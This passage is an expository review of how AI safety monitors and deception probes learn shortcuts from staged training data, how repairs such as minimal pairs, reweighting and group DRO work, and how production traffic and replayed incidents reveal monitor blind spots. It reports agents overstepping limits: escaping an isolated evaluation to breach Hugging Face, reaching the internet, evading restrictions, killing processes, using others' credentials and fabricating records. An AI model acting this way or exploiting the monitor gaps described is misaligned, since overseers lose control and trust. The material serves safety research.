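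The usual test did not reveal the problem, because every version scored close to 1.00 on it. Against the twins, median AUROC was 0.87 for the standard probe, 0.92 for the improved classifier and 0.98 for the final version, which also used the matched examples. The lower false alarm rate did not reduce recall. With about the same number of alarms to check, the final version stopped a median 95% of successful attacks, compared with 79% for the standard probe, although most of that gain came from the classifier. These results cover only applications that the probes had seen in training, and logs of ordinary use would supply matched examples only if they included the same tasks.

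Mixing real and synthetic data can also do harm if the two parts have different proportions of bad cases. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. A classifier trained on the original traffic had an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.97 on the original test data. Training on synthetic traffic gave 0.96, but training on a mixture gave 0.87. The paper attributes the drop to the uncontrolled proportions of attacks and benign traffic in the mixture, which biased the classifier towards the more common class. Unequal proportions in the real and synthetic parts would also have made any sign of a record's origin predictive of its class. For example, if 10% of the real records and 50% of the synthetic ones are attacks, a record that looks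 synthetic is five times as likely to be an attack as one that looks real.

### Real right answers and generated wrong ones

The labels in a dataset can match whether text is real or generated without a model using that difference as a shortcut. Xin (2026) examined this in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, using GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions. Its makers cut a passage out of a real document and had a language model write plausible wrong replacements, so the correct answer is always real text and the wrong ones are always generated. The dataset is for training reasoning models, not monitors, but it has the same flaw as synthetic test data for monitors.

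Xin first tried to separate real from generated answers with five surface statistics, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. On 315,499 answers, the better of two classifiers had an AUROC of 0.562, close to chance. A classifier that also used the text's meaning or phrasing might do better.

On code, the better classifier's AUROC was only 0.416. Xin looked at ten code questions and found that every wrong answer was a copy of the correct one with a single change, such as a reversed comparison. Xin attributes the low score to this similarity, but nearly identical classes should produce a score of about 0.5, which is what the simpler classifier got (0.503). With more than 100,000 code answers, 0.416 is too far from 0.5 to be due to chance. The patterns that the better classifier had learned must, on balance, have been misleading on code.

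To find out whether a model would use the difference, Xin made a control dataset by rewriting all the answers, right and wrong, in the same way, much as METR ran all its reasoning traces through one editor. Code received only cosmetic changes, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the deliberate errors. Xin then trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on the same number of rewritten ones. The measure of shortcut use was:

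Exploitation gap = accuracy with all answers rewritten − accuracy with one wrong answer restored to its original wording

Xin reasoned that a model that had learned to favour authentic-looking text should choose the restored answer more often, which would lower its accuracy. The gap was 0.021 for the model trained on the original data and 0.027 for the control, so training on the original data did not increase it.

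This is weak evidence that the shortcut went unused. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and neither learned to do the task. Their accuracies on the rewritten questions were 0.212 and 0.233, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. With 900 test questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, which is more than either gap. A model that can't answer the questions is also unlikely to have learned a subtle cue to the answers.

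The test also has a problem that a longer run would not fix. The restored wrong answer, like every wrong answer in the dataset, was written by a language model. Learning to prefer real text would not make a model more likely to choose that answer, and learning to avoid the generator's style would make it less likely to. A better test would put real text in a wrong answer.

### Real traffic in a simulated network

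Intrusion detection provides an older and more informative case. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory released five weeks of data from a simulated network, made for a competition funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Custom software imitated hundreds of users, and the laboratory attacked the network with 58 known exploits. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated background traffic with real traffic from a server at their university to look for artefacts.

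They began with a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each packet that requests a new connection, records which values occur in attack-free traffic, and raises an alarm when a new value appears. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original competition had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

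This was possible because the simulation had too few sources. Connection requests came from 29 addresses in the simulated background and 24,924 in the real traffic. New addresses were therefore rare in the simulation, and many attacks came from new addresses. On a public web server, new visitors are normal. The "time to live" field, a counter that limits how long a packet can circulate, also exposed attacks. It had 9 values in the simulated traffic and 177 in the real traffic, and many attacks stood out because they had the value 253. Individual simulated computers looked much like real ones, and the researchers concluded that the likely fault was a lack of variety among sources.

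Mahoney and Chan then mixed each hour of simulated traffic with an hour of real traffic, in both the training and test data, and left the simulated attacks in place. The one-byte detector that had found 79 attacks now found none. They also tested more serious detectors and judged whether the feature behind each detection was a plausible sign of that attack. For example, a forged sender address is a plausible sign of an attack that forges addresses, but a new address is not one of an attack on a public website. The table shows results at 100 false alarms.

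| Detector | Detected, simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Detected, mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD, with time to live | 76 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Time to live was the main reason for 36 of PHAD's detections in the simulated traffic and 2 in the mixed traffic. The plausible share of its detections rose from 41% to 76%, but the number of plausible detections fell for every detector in the table. Real traffic contains many harmless oddities, such as damaged packets and misspelled commands, so a detector needs a stricter threshold to stay within 100 false alarms. The fall in detections therefore reflects both the loss of artefacts and a harder task. The researchers judged plausibility themselves and call their criteria somewhat subjective.

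This real data was one-sided, since all the attacks were still simulated, as was half of the background. It still worked well for two reasons. These detectors learn only from attack-free traffic and flag what is new or rare, so they never see labels and can't learn that simulated traffic tends to be bad. The simulated background also stayed in the training data, so signs of simulation were not new.

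The formula for diluting a cue does not apply to most of these detectors, because they care whether a value has occurred before, not how often it occurs in each class. The values they know after mixing are the union of the simulated and the real ones:

max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R

Here r_S, r_R and r_M are the numbers of different values in the simulated, real and mixed traffic. For the addresses, r_M must lie between 24,924 and 24,953, so the mixed traffic is about as varied as the real traffic alone. By contrast, a monitor trained on labelled transcripts learns from how often a cue occurs in each class, so the same mixture could leave its existing shortcuts in place and add a new one based on whether a transcript is real or simulated.

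Adding real traffic could correct only the features that varied within it. All the real traffic came from one server, so it had only one destination address, and the researchers could not test whether the simulated destination addresses were an artefact. All five of LERAD's remaining implausible detections relied on that field. The researchers also found that 33 of the 82,013 real web requests looked like attempts to break into Windows machines. A detector would have been right to flag these requests, but the scoring would have counted the alarms as false.

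## Repairs that use no real data

A developer without suitable real records can still weaken a shortcut by changing the staged data or how a monitor learns from them. Most of these methods come from research on image and sentence classifiers between 2019 and 2022. Researchers have since applied some of them to safeguards for language models and agents.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a bad record and a benign one that differ only in the step that makes the first one bad. To build a pair, the developer takes a bad record, replaces or authorises that step, and leaves the rest unchanged. Any cue in the unchanged part then occurs equally often in both classes.

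*MobileGrail* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a phone. Software records the effect of every action, and a verifier checks whether the effect exceeds what the user authorised. *MobileGrail* pairs each unsafe run with one that performs the same operation but is benign, either because the new request authorises it or because permissible content has replaced the prohibited content. A monitor trained on such pairs can't get the label from the tool's name, which is how the lookup table for AgentDojo-Traj got it.

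*StepGuard* (2026) keeps a simulated transcript up to the unsafe action and regenerates the rest in two safe versions. In one, the agent refuses the action, and in the other it recognises the risk and finds a safe alternative. *StepGuard* also adds a benign transcript that uses the same tools. The safe versions may well mention the risk, so a guard could learn to treat such remarks as a sign of safety, even though a misbehaving agent can write them too.

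Paired safe and unsafe examples often differ in more than the unsafe act. *CompanionSafe* (2026) makes each pair by cutting a chatbot conversation just before and just after the first offending reply, so the unsafe example is always longer. If the first offence were equally likely at each of the first ten replies, length alone would have an AUROC of only 0.55 over the whole dataset, but it would identify the unsafe example in every pair. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), one pair contrasts a question about building an explosive device at home with one about building a birdhouse at home. The questions have the same structure, but a monitor could still pick out the harmful one from the word "explosive".

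The largest application is a dataset of web pages for browser agents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains a prompt injection. They trained small detectors on 29,500 of the pairs with this loss:

L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f is the detector's score, x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean partner. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for classifying a page wrongly or with too little confidence. The last term adds a penalty unless the attacked page's score exceeds its partner's by about the margin m. If the score is a sum of contributions from the shared content and from the injection, the shared contributions cancel in f(x⁺) − f(x⁻), so a detector can't reduce this penalty by learning page topics or layouts.

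The text detector had an F1 of 0.983 and a false positive rate of 1.4% on the HTML of the test pages. The best prompted model, GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 of 0.916 and a false positive rate of 14.3%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of pairing, because the prompted models were not trained on the dataset, while the detector's test pairs came from the same pipeline as its training pairs. The repair also used real data, since 32,187 of the injections came from live websites.

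The pipeline may have created a new shortcut. To protect privacy, a language model rewrote the text around each injection but left the injection unchanged, so only the attacked page in each pair contains a passage that the model did not write. Inserting harmless text from another source into the clean pages would show whether the detector relies on this difference.

Pairs are also useful for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items that usually changed the correct label. They measured consistency, the share of these small sets in which a model gets every answer right. Suppose the two items in each pair have different correct labels, but both contain or both lack the phrase in the running example. A detector that uses only the phrase would give both items the same answer,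 so its consistency would be zero, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the changed items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that such a test can reveal a faulty decision rule but can't confirm a correct one, because no set of edits is complete.

### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of existing examples, with the opposite label, to the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment without unnecessary changes, taking about five minutes per review. The word "horror" had predicted a negative review, but the workers had no reason to remove it, so it then appeared in positive reviews too.

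Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on equal numbers of reviews. The table shows the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier and of BERT, a pretrained language model, on original and revised test reviews.

| Training reviews | Word-based, original | Word-based, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Half original, half revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

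The workers who revised the training reviews also revised the test reviews, so results on other datasets are more informative. On Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, augmentation helped in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points. In the remaining comparison, one model lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews.

They also tested the method on SNLI, the language inference dataset whose labels a classifier can often guess from the hypothesis alone. Augmentation reduced a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy on original test items from 60.2% to 44.0%. Always choosing the most common label gets 34.7%, so the artefacts were weaker but still present.

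Editing leaves detectable traces. BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy. These traces did not predict a review's label, because workers had edited reviews in both directions, from positive to negative and from negative to positive. If a developer only turned bad transcripts into benign ones, signs of editing would predict that a transcript is benign.

A second weakness is that a model can learn to ignore genuine evidence that the edits leave unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) divides the features of an example into robust ones, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which don't. An ideal edit changes all the robust features and none of the spurious ones, but editors often change only one or two robust features. The others stay the same in both versions, so they look as uninformative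 as spurious ones. If every benign version of a sabotage transcript differed only in whether the agent uploads a file, a monitor could learn to watch for uploads and ignore an agent that switches off logging.

Looser edits can reduce this problem but give less control over cues. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to rewrite larger parts of a review. In some settings, training on these rewrites produced better sentiment classifiers than training on people's minimal edits.

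For image safeguards, *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that adding safe versions of unsafe pictures helped small classifiers generalise to withheld pictures when training data was scarce. However, the withheld pictures came from the same collection as the originals. *Shieldstral* (2026) keeps the content the same and varies the question, so the content alone can't reveal the answer. The same violent message is a positive example for "does this promote violence?" and a negative one for a category it doesn't violate.

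Varying the style of training data has improved deception probes. Kumar found that probes trained only on neutrally worded contrast pairs failed after trivial changes of wording, but adding versions in four styles made them work on styles absent from training. The repaired probes probably still detect the deceptive prompt instead of the lie, because every style would keep that prompt. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, likewise found that probes trained on a contrasting pair of instructions flagged some responses that were not deceptive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. A single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108.

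### Filtering out what a weak model solves

Adversarial filtering removes examples instead of adding them. It assumes that an example contains an artefact if a very simple classifier can label it. The best-known version, AFLite, was first used to build *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning. Its makers fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 of their 53,000 items, discarded those items, and used the model to turn the other 47,000 into numerical representations for filtering. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes the filter itself:

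1. Train a linear classifier on a random part of the data.
2. Have it predict the labels of the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 20 times with different random parts.
4. Give each example e the score (times predicted correctly) / (times predicted).
5. Remove the examples that score above 0.8.

AFLite doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras et al., 2020) reports that it also removes examples with previously unknown biases. The word-frequency filter of McKenzie and colleagues is similar but considers only vocabulary. STRIDE's realism loop, by contrast, rates each transcript alone, so it can pass transcripts that look realistic individually but differ systematically between the classes.

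Filtering can remove too many transcripts. In the 200-transcript example, a weak classifier that learned the phrase would label 180 transcripts correctly and the 20 exceptions wrongly. Removing all 180 at once would leave ten bad transcripts without the phrase and ten benign ones with it, so the phrase would perfectly predict the opposite label. Gururangan and colleagues described this danger of deletion. A developer who removes a few transcripts at a time and retrains the classifier could stop when the phrase no longer predicts the label, with ten transcripts left in each of the four groups.

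The score also can't distinguish an artefact from obvious misbehaviour. If an agent deletes a customer database and announces it, the transcript is easy to classify because the misbehaviour is obvious, but a filter would still discard it. A monitor trained on the remaining transcripts might miss blatant cases, and recall on a filtered test set would be weak evidence of recall in deployment. Gardner and colleagues also note that using a model to select data biases the data towards that model's failures. A filtered test set may therefore be unfairly hard for monitors built on the filtering model.

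### Reweighting the exceptions

Reweighting keeps every transcript but makes the exceptions to the shortcut count for more. In the example, the exceptions are the ten bad transcripts without the phrase and the ten benign ones with it. Giving each of them weight 9 makes the four groups equal:

| Group | Transcripts | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, with the phrase | 90 | 1 | 90 |
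| Bad, without it | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Benign, with the phrase | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Benign, without it | 90 | 1 | 90 |

By weight, the phrase now occurs in half of each class, so a detector that uses only the phrase has a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The price is precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted transcripts that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 360² / (180 × 1² + 20 × 9²) = 129,600 / 1,800 = 72

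Reweighting reduces the effective size of each class from 100 to 36. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts in both groups, the 95% margin of error on its recall grows from about 6 points to about 10. Reweighting still wastes less data than cutting every group down to ten, which would leave 40 transcripts in total.

The loss grows quickly with the number of cues. Suppose a second cue, such as length, is just as strong and independent of the phrase within each class. Only one transcript in each class would then be an exception to both cues, and balancing all the combinations would reduce the effective size to about 26. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that upweight minority groups, and adds that a few examples poorly represent the variety within a group.

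Labelling errors also do more harm. A bad transcript that contains the phrase but is mislabelled "benign" looks like an exception. If four of the 200 labels were wrong in this way, those four transcripts would have 10% of the total weight instead of 2%.

Worst-group training sets the weights during training instead of in advance. The method, called group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the loss of whichever group g is doing worst:

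min over θ of max over g of average loss(θ, examples in g)

Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this method fails when applied naively to large networks. Such a network can fit every training example perfectly, memorising the exceptions if necessary. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the method has nothing to correct. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, solved much of the problem. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

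A later replication on other data, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), was less favourable. Group DRO improved results on most datasets, but generally by less than two other correction methods did. On one artificial dataset, the network had misclassified nearly all the minority examples, and group DRO corrected about half of them. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), noisy labels are also a hazard, because the method keeps adjusting the network to fit the group with the most errors.

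### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) proposes retraining only a network's last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a decision. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes everything but the last layer, and fits that layer again on a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The method assumes that the network has already learned the useful features and merely gives the cue too much weight.

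Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group, but the resulting models remain susceptible to spurious correlations. The frozen layers still represent the cue, so the new last layer can still use it. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that even a good worst-group score does not prove that the earlier layers ignore the cue.

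An activation probe is already a small classifier on top of a frozen model, so this repair means retraining the probe on balanced data. In the running example, the balanced set would have 40 transcripts, while a probe may take thousands of activation values as input, so many different probes would fit the 40 transcripts perfectly, and some would rely on other cues.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses this by restricting deception probes to some directions in the model's activations. The researchers trained the probes on roleplaying scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. A language model that judged the directions could partly identify the useful ones without any data from the test scenarios, but a developer preparing for unknown misbehaviour has no such data to improve the selection.

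### What each method needs to know

| Method | Must someone name the cue? | What else it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs and counterfactual augmentation | No | The exact act that makes a record bad | Edits leave traces or miss genuine evidence |
| Adversarial filtering | No | A weak classifier and data to spare | Discards easy but genuine cases |
| Reweighting and group DRO | Yes | The cue's value for every training record | Few exceptions, so noisy results |
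| Last-layer retraining | Yes | A small set balanced for the cue | The network still represents the cue |

Some variants of reweighting don't require developers to name the cue. They train a first model, then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. In the running example, a first model that relied on the phrase would get exactly the 20 exceptions wrong. The method would also give more weight to any mislabelled transcripts, and developers usually still need a small validation set with known groups to tune it.

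The other methods require shortcuts to be identified first, and audits can do this. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text classifiers for shortcuts and describes them as readable rules, which can serve as group labels or as templates for edits. In agent data, Demirkiran and Ernstberger's audit had already identified command length, a tag and tool names. However, balancing one of these cues would not remove any cue that has not been identified.

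### Testing a repair on data that had no part in it

Developers usually choose a repair, and settings such as the number of added examples, by looking at test results, which makes the test set part of the design process. Suppose a developer compares ten repairs on 100 transcripts, and all ten have a true balanced accuracy of 0.80. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.04, so if the errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.86.

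A fresh sample from the same source removes this selection effect but keeps the source's artefacts. For example, the same model and prompt produced both PIGuard's repair sentences and the NotInject test. The final test therefore needs data from sources, such as another generator, environment or collection of prompts, that the developer did not use to find the shortcut, write the new examples or choose the settings.

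In *PIDS-Bench*, researchers added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of two prompt injection detectors. They removed duplicates of the test prompts, then measured false positives on the benchmark's two groups of harmless prompts.

| Harmless test prompts flagged | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
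| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Both together | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

The repair had no measurable effect on the public prompts for DeBERTa, and DistilBERT's 7-point improvement on them could be due to chance variation between training runs. The combined figure, which suggests that the repair halved the problem, also includes the written prompts, on which the repair looks almost perfect. Training with 100, 200 or 300 added prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference. F1 hardly changed on the ordinary test set but fell slightly on medical, legal, financial and programming text, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT.

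Changing the alarm threshold would not have been enough either. Before the repair, DeBERTa's lowest achievable false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 22.6% when its F1 on the ordinary test had to stay at 0.95 or higher.

The researchers did find a likely target for a better repair. Before augmentation, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as a request to act as some character, and 24.7% of the others. Harmless training prompts that contain such instructions might therefore help more than the 419 did. But a developer who wrote them because of this result would need a new collection of prompts for the final test, having already used the 872 public prompts to design the repair.

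## What production traffic can show

Developers can run a monitor on production traffic to get data that wasn't used to build it. These records contain no traces of staging, and they show how often the monitor raises false alarms in the work it is supposed to watch. But they are unlabeled, and people usually read only the ones the monitor flags.

### Failures that no test contained

Real use can reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A researcher writing synthetic transcripts of misbehaviour would be unlikely to invent this case, since the request is ordinary and the agent apparently thought it was obeying.

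OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports several failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions for participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model published them there.

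OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of single actions. The company says that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production. That is a good reason to build tests from real incidents, but OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and made several other changes before restoring access.

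Production traffic has gaps too. When a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the agent would have done next. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic reflects the habits of its own researchers, and that changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models. Deployment Simulation makes comparison easier by giving every model the same conversations. Some serious failures may be too rare to appear at all, so OpenAI looks for them with auditor agents, which repeatedly alter a task and its environment to find ways a model might misbehave. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials and others that made up replacement records without telling the user. Because these cases come from constructed environments, they may contain the same signs of a test as other staged data.

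### Precision without recall

Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain an incident. A monitor flags 500 transcripts, and reviewers find that 40 of these contain an incident.

| | Incident | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 99,490 | 99,500 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The reviewers see only the flagged transcripts. From these they can calculate the precision, 40 / 500 = 8%. The recall is 40 / 50 = 80%, but to calculate it they would need to know about the ten missed incidents, which are one in every 9,950 unflagged transcripts. If the monitor had missed 360 incidents instead of ten, its recall would be 10%, but the reviewers would still have found the same 40 incidents among 500 flags.

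Production traffic gives a much better estimate of the monitor's false positive rate than of its miss rate. The false positive rate is 0.46% whether the monitor missed ten incidents or 360, because nearly all the transcripts are benign either way.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts gives a poor estimate of recall when misses are rare. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of the ten misses. If reviewers find none, the 95% upper limit on the number of misses is about 300, so recall could be anywhere from about 12% to 100%. Reviewers would need to read about 25,800 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

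The absence of alerts is just as hard to interpret. If a monitor with recall R raises no alerts, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of incidents is about 3 / R. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents, described by Tarre in March 2026, had raised no alert at the highest severity in tens of millions of runs. The upper limit for those runs is about four incidents if the monitor catches 80% of the most serious ones, and about 300 if it catches 1%.

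### Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers: activation probes, a language-model reviewer, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the resulting alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the system, explains that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag, because it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

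In the example, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten misses. The method becomes useful with more traffic. If the monitor had the same error rates on ten million transcripts, it would catch 4,000 incidents and miss 1,000, and about 50 of the misses would be in the sample. Multiplying those 50 by 20 would give an estimate of 1,000 misses, and so an estimated recall of 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 76% to 85%.

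That calculation assumes the reviewer detects every incident it receives. If it detected all 4,000 flagged incidents but only 60% of the missed ones, the estimate would be 87% instead of 80%. Storf and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their filters the hidden plan, but real traffic comes with no such plan. To measure what both layers miss, people would have to read some transcripts that neither layer had flagged.

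According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents and its frontier training runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The 5% sample therefore does not measure misses in that traffic, which depend on the reviewer and the later layers.

### When few alarms are a bad sign

False alarms in production can expose a shortcut. The phrase detector from the earlier example flags benign transcripts three times as often in deployment as in testing, and a developer would notice the increase immediately.

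A monitor that relies on signs that a transcript was staged could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose such a sign occurs in 95% of bad test transcripts but in only 0.1% of real transcripts, whether bad or benign. If 50 of 100,000 real transcripts were bad, the monitor would raise about 100 alarms and probably catch none of the 50. To the developer, this would look much like a monitor with few false alarms watching well-behaved agents. The developer can't use benign traffic to distinguish the two situations, because they differ in how the monitor handles bad transcripts.

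### What developers should measure

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes measurements that would make it easier to judge offline monitors, which review an agent's actions after it has carried them out. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about their offline monitors. Both companies test these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

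GovAI considers the published results insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Agreement with employee reports can make a monitor's recall look higher than it is. In the example, suppose that employees report 20 of the 50 incidents and the monitor flags all 20. If the reports were a random sample of incidents, this would suggest a recall of at least 86%, although the true recall is 80%. If employees report only blatant cases, the monitor could flag those 20 and miss the other 30, for a recall of 40%.

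GovAI recommends that companies report three shares:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment (c);
- the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review (p);
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate (e).

If attacks are as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere, the chance that one leads to a response is:

D = c · p · e

With 95% coverage, 80% of attacks reaching review and 75% of those escalated, D is only 57%, although none of the three figures looks alarming on its own. GovAI also wants companies to report how long they take to detect an attack, since a correct alert may come too late to prevent harm.

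Its last recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise p and e are uninformative. If a shortcut had raised the measured p to 80% when the true p was 40%, the true D would be 28.5%. Reviewers may also react differently to an attack that looks staged, which would affect e.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors all internal traffic from its coding agents. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads.

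### Replaying recorded incidents

A recorded incident can test a monitor on misbehaviour that nobody requested. OpenAI has replayed incidents both by running the agent again and by using the recorded activity.

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI ran the model again with new safeguards in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed action, the agent tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. This did no damage because the command timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its original actions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from differences in the model's behavior.

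Later in 2026, OpenAI replayed recorded activity from a more serious incident. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the expanded system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A replay keeps the agents' behaviour fixed, but it can't show how they would have responded to an intervention.

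OpenAI had expanded the system after the July incident, so the incident may have influenced the design. If it did, the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle new incidents. Diario TI also notes that no independent validation of the result has appeared. During the original incident, OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the evaluation at all. In GovAI's terms, c was zero for that workload, which no test of the monitors' accuracy would have revealed.

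In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the live monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The case is a partial check on the monitors because nobody could have tuned them to this incident beforehand, but a single detection does not show how many other incidents they missed. The 30-minute replay time comes from a different incident, so the two times do not show that the monitors work faster live than in a replay.

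OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated incidents, according to Business Standard. Simulations can supply enough cases to measure recall precisely. If a monitor catches 450 of 500 simulated attacks, its recall on them is 90%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. A developer may have only ten recorded incidents. Even if the monitor caught all ten, the developer could conclude only that its recall on similar incidents is probably above 74%.

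Comparing the two scores could reveal a shortcut that exists only in the simulations, but with ten recorded incidents, the difference would have to be large. A monitor with 90% recall on real incidents has about a 1% chance of catching six or fewer of the ten, so a score that low would be a clear warning. But a monitor with only 70% recall would still catch seven or more about 65% of the time. The recorded incidents also need to be representative, which depends on how the developer found them.

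### Searching by users' reactions

Developers can't read all their traffic, so they look for incidents where they expect to find them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that uses reasoning models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's sentiment gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it, and group the cases by theme. OpenAI runs this only on conversations that users' settings allow it to use.

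Conversations with falling sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Some of these violations would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction. For example, one user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could have meant either particular cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant and wrote code that deleted whole rows. The user replied that all the data was gone.

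Another case was found partly by luck. ChatGPT had polished a user's increasingly intense pleas to another person for money, which may have been part of a romance scam. The search found the conversation because the pleas mentioned the user's distress. If the user had asked for a cheerful message instead, the search might well have missed it.

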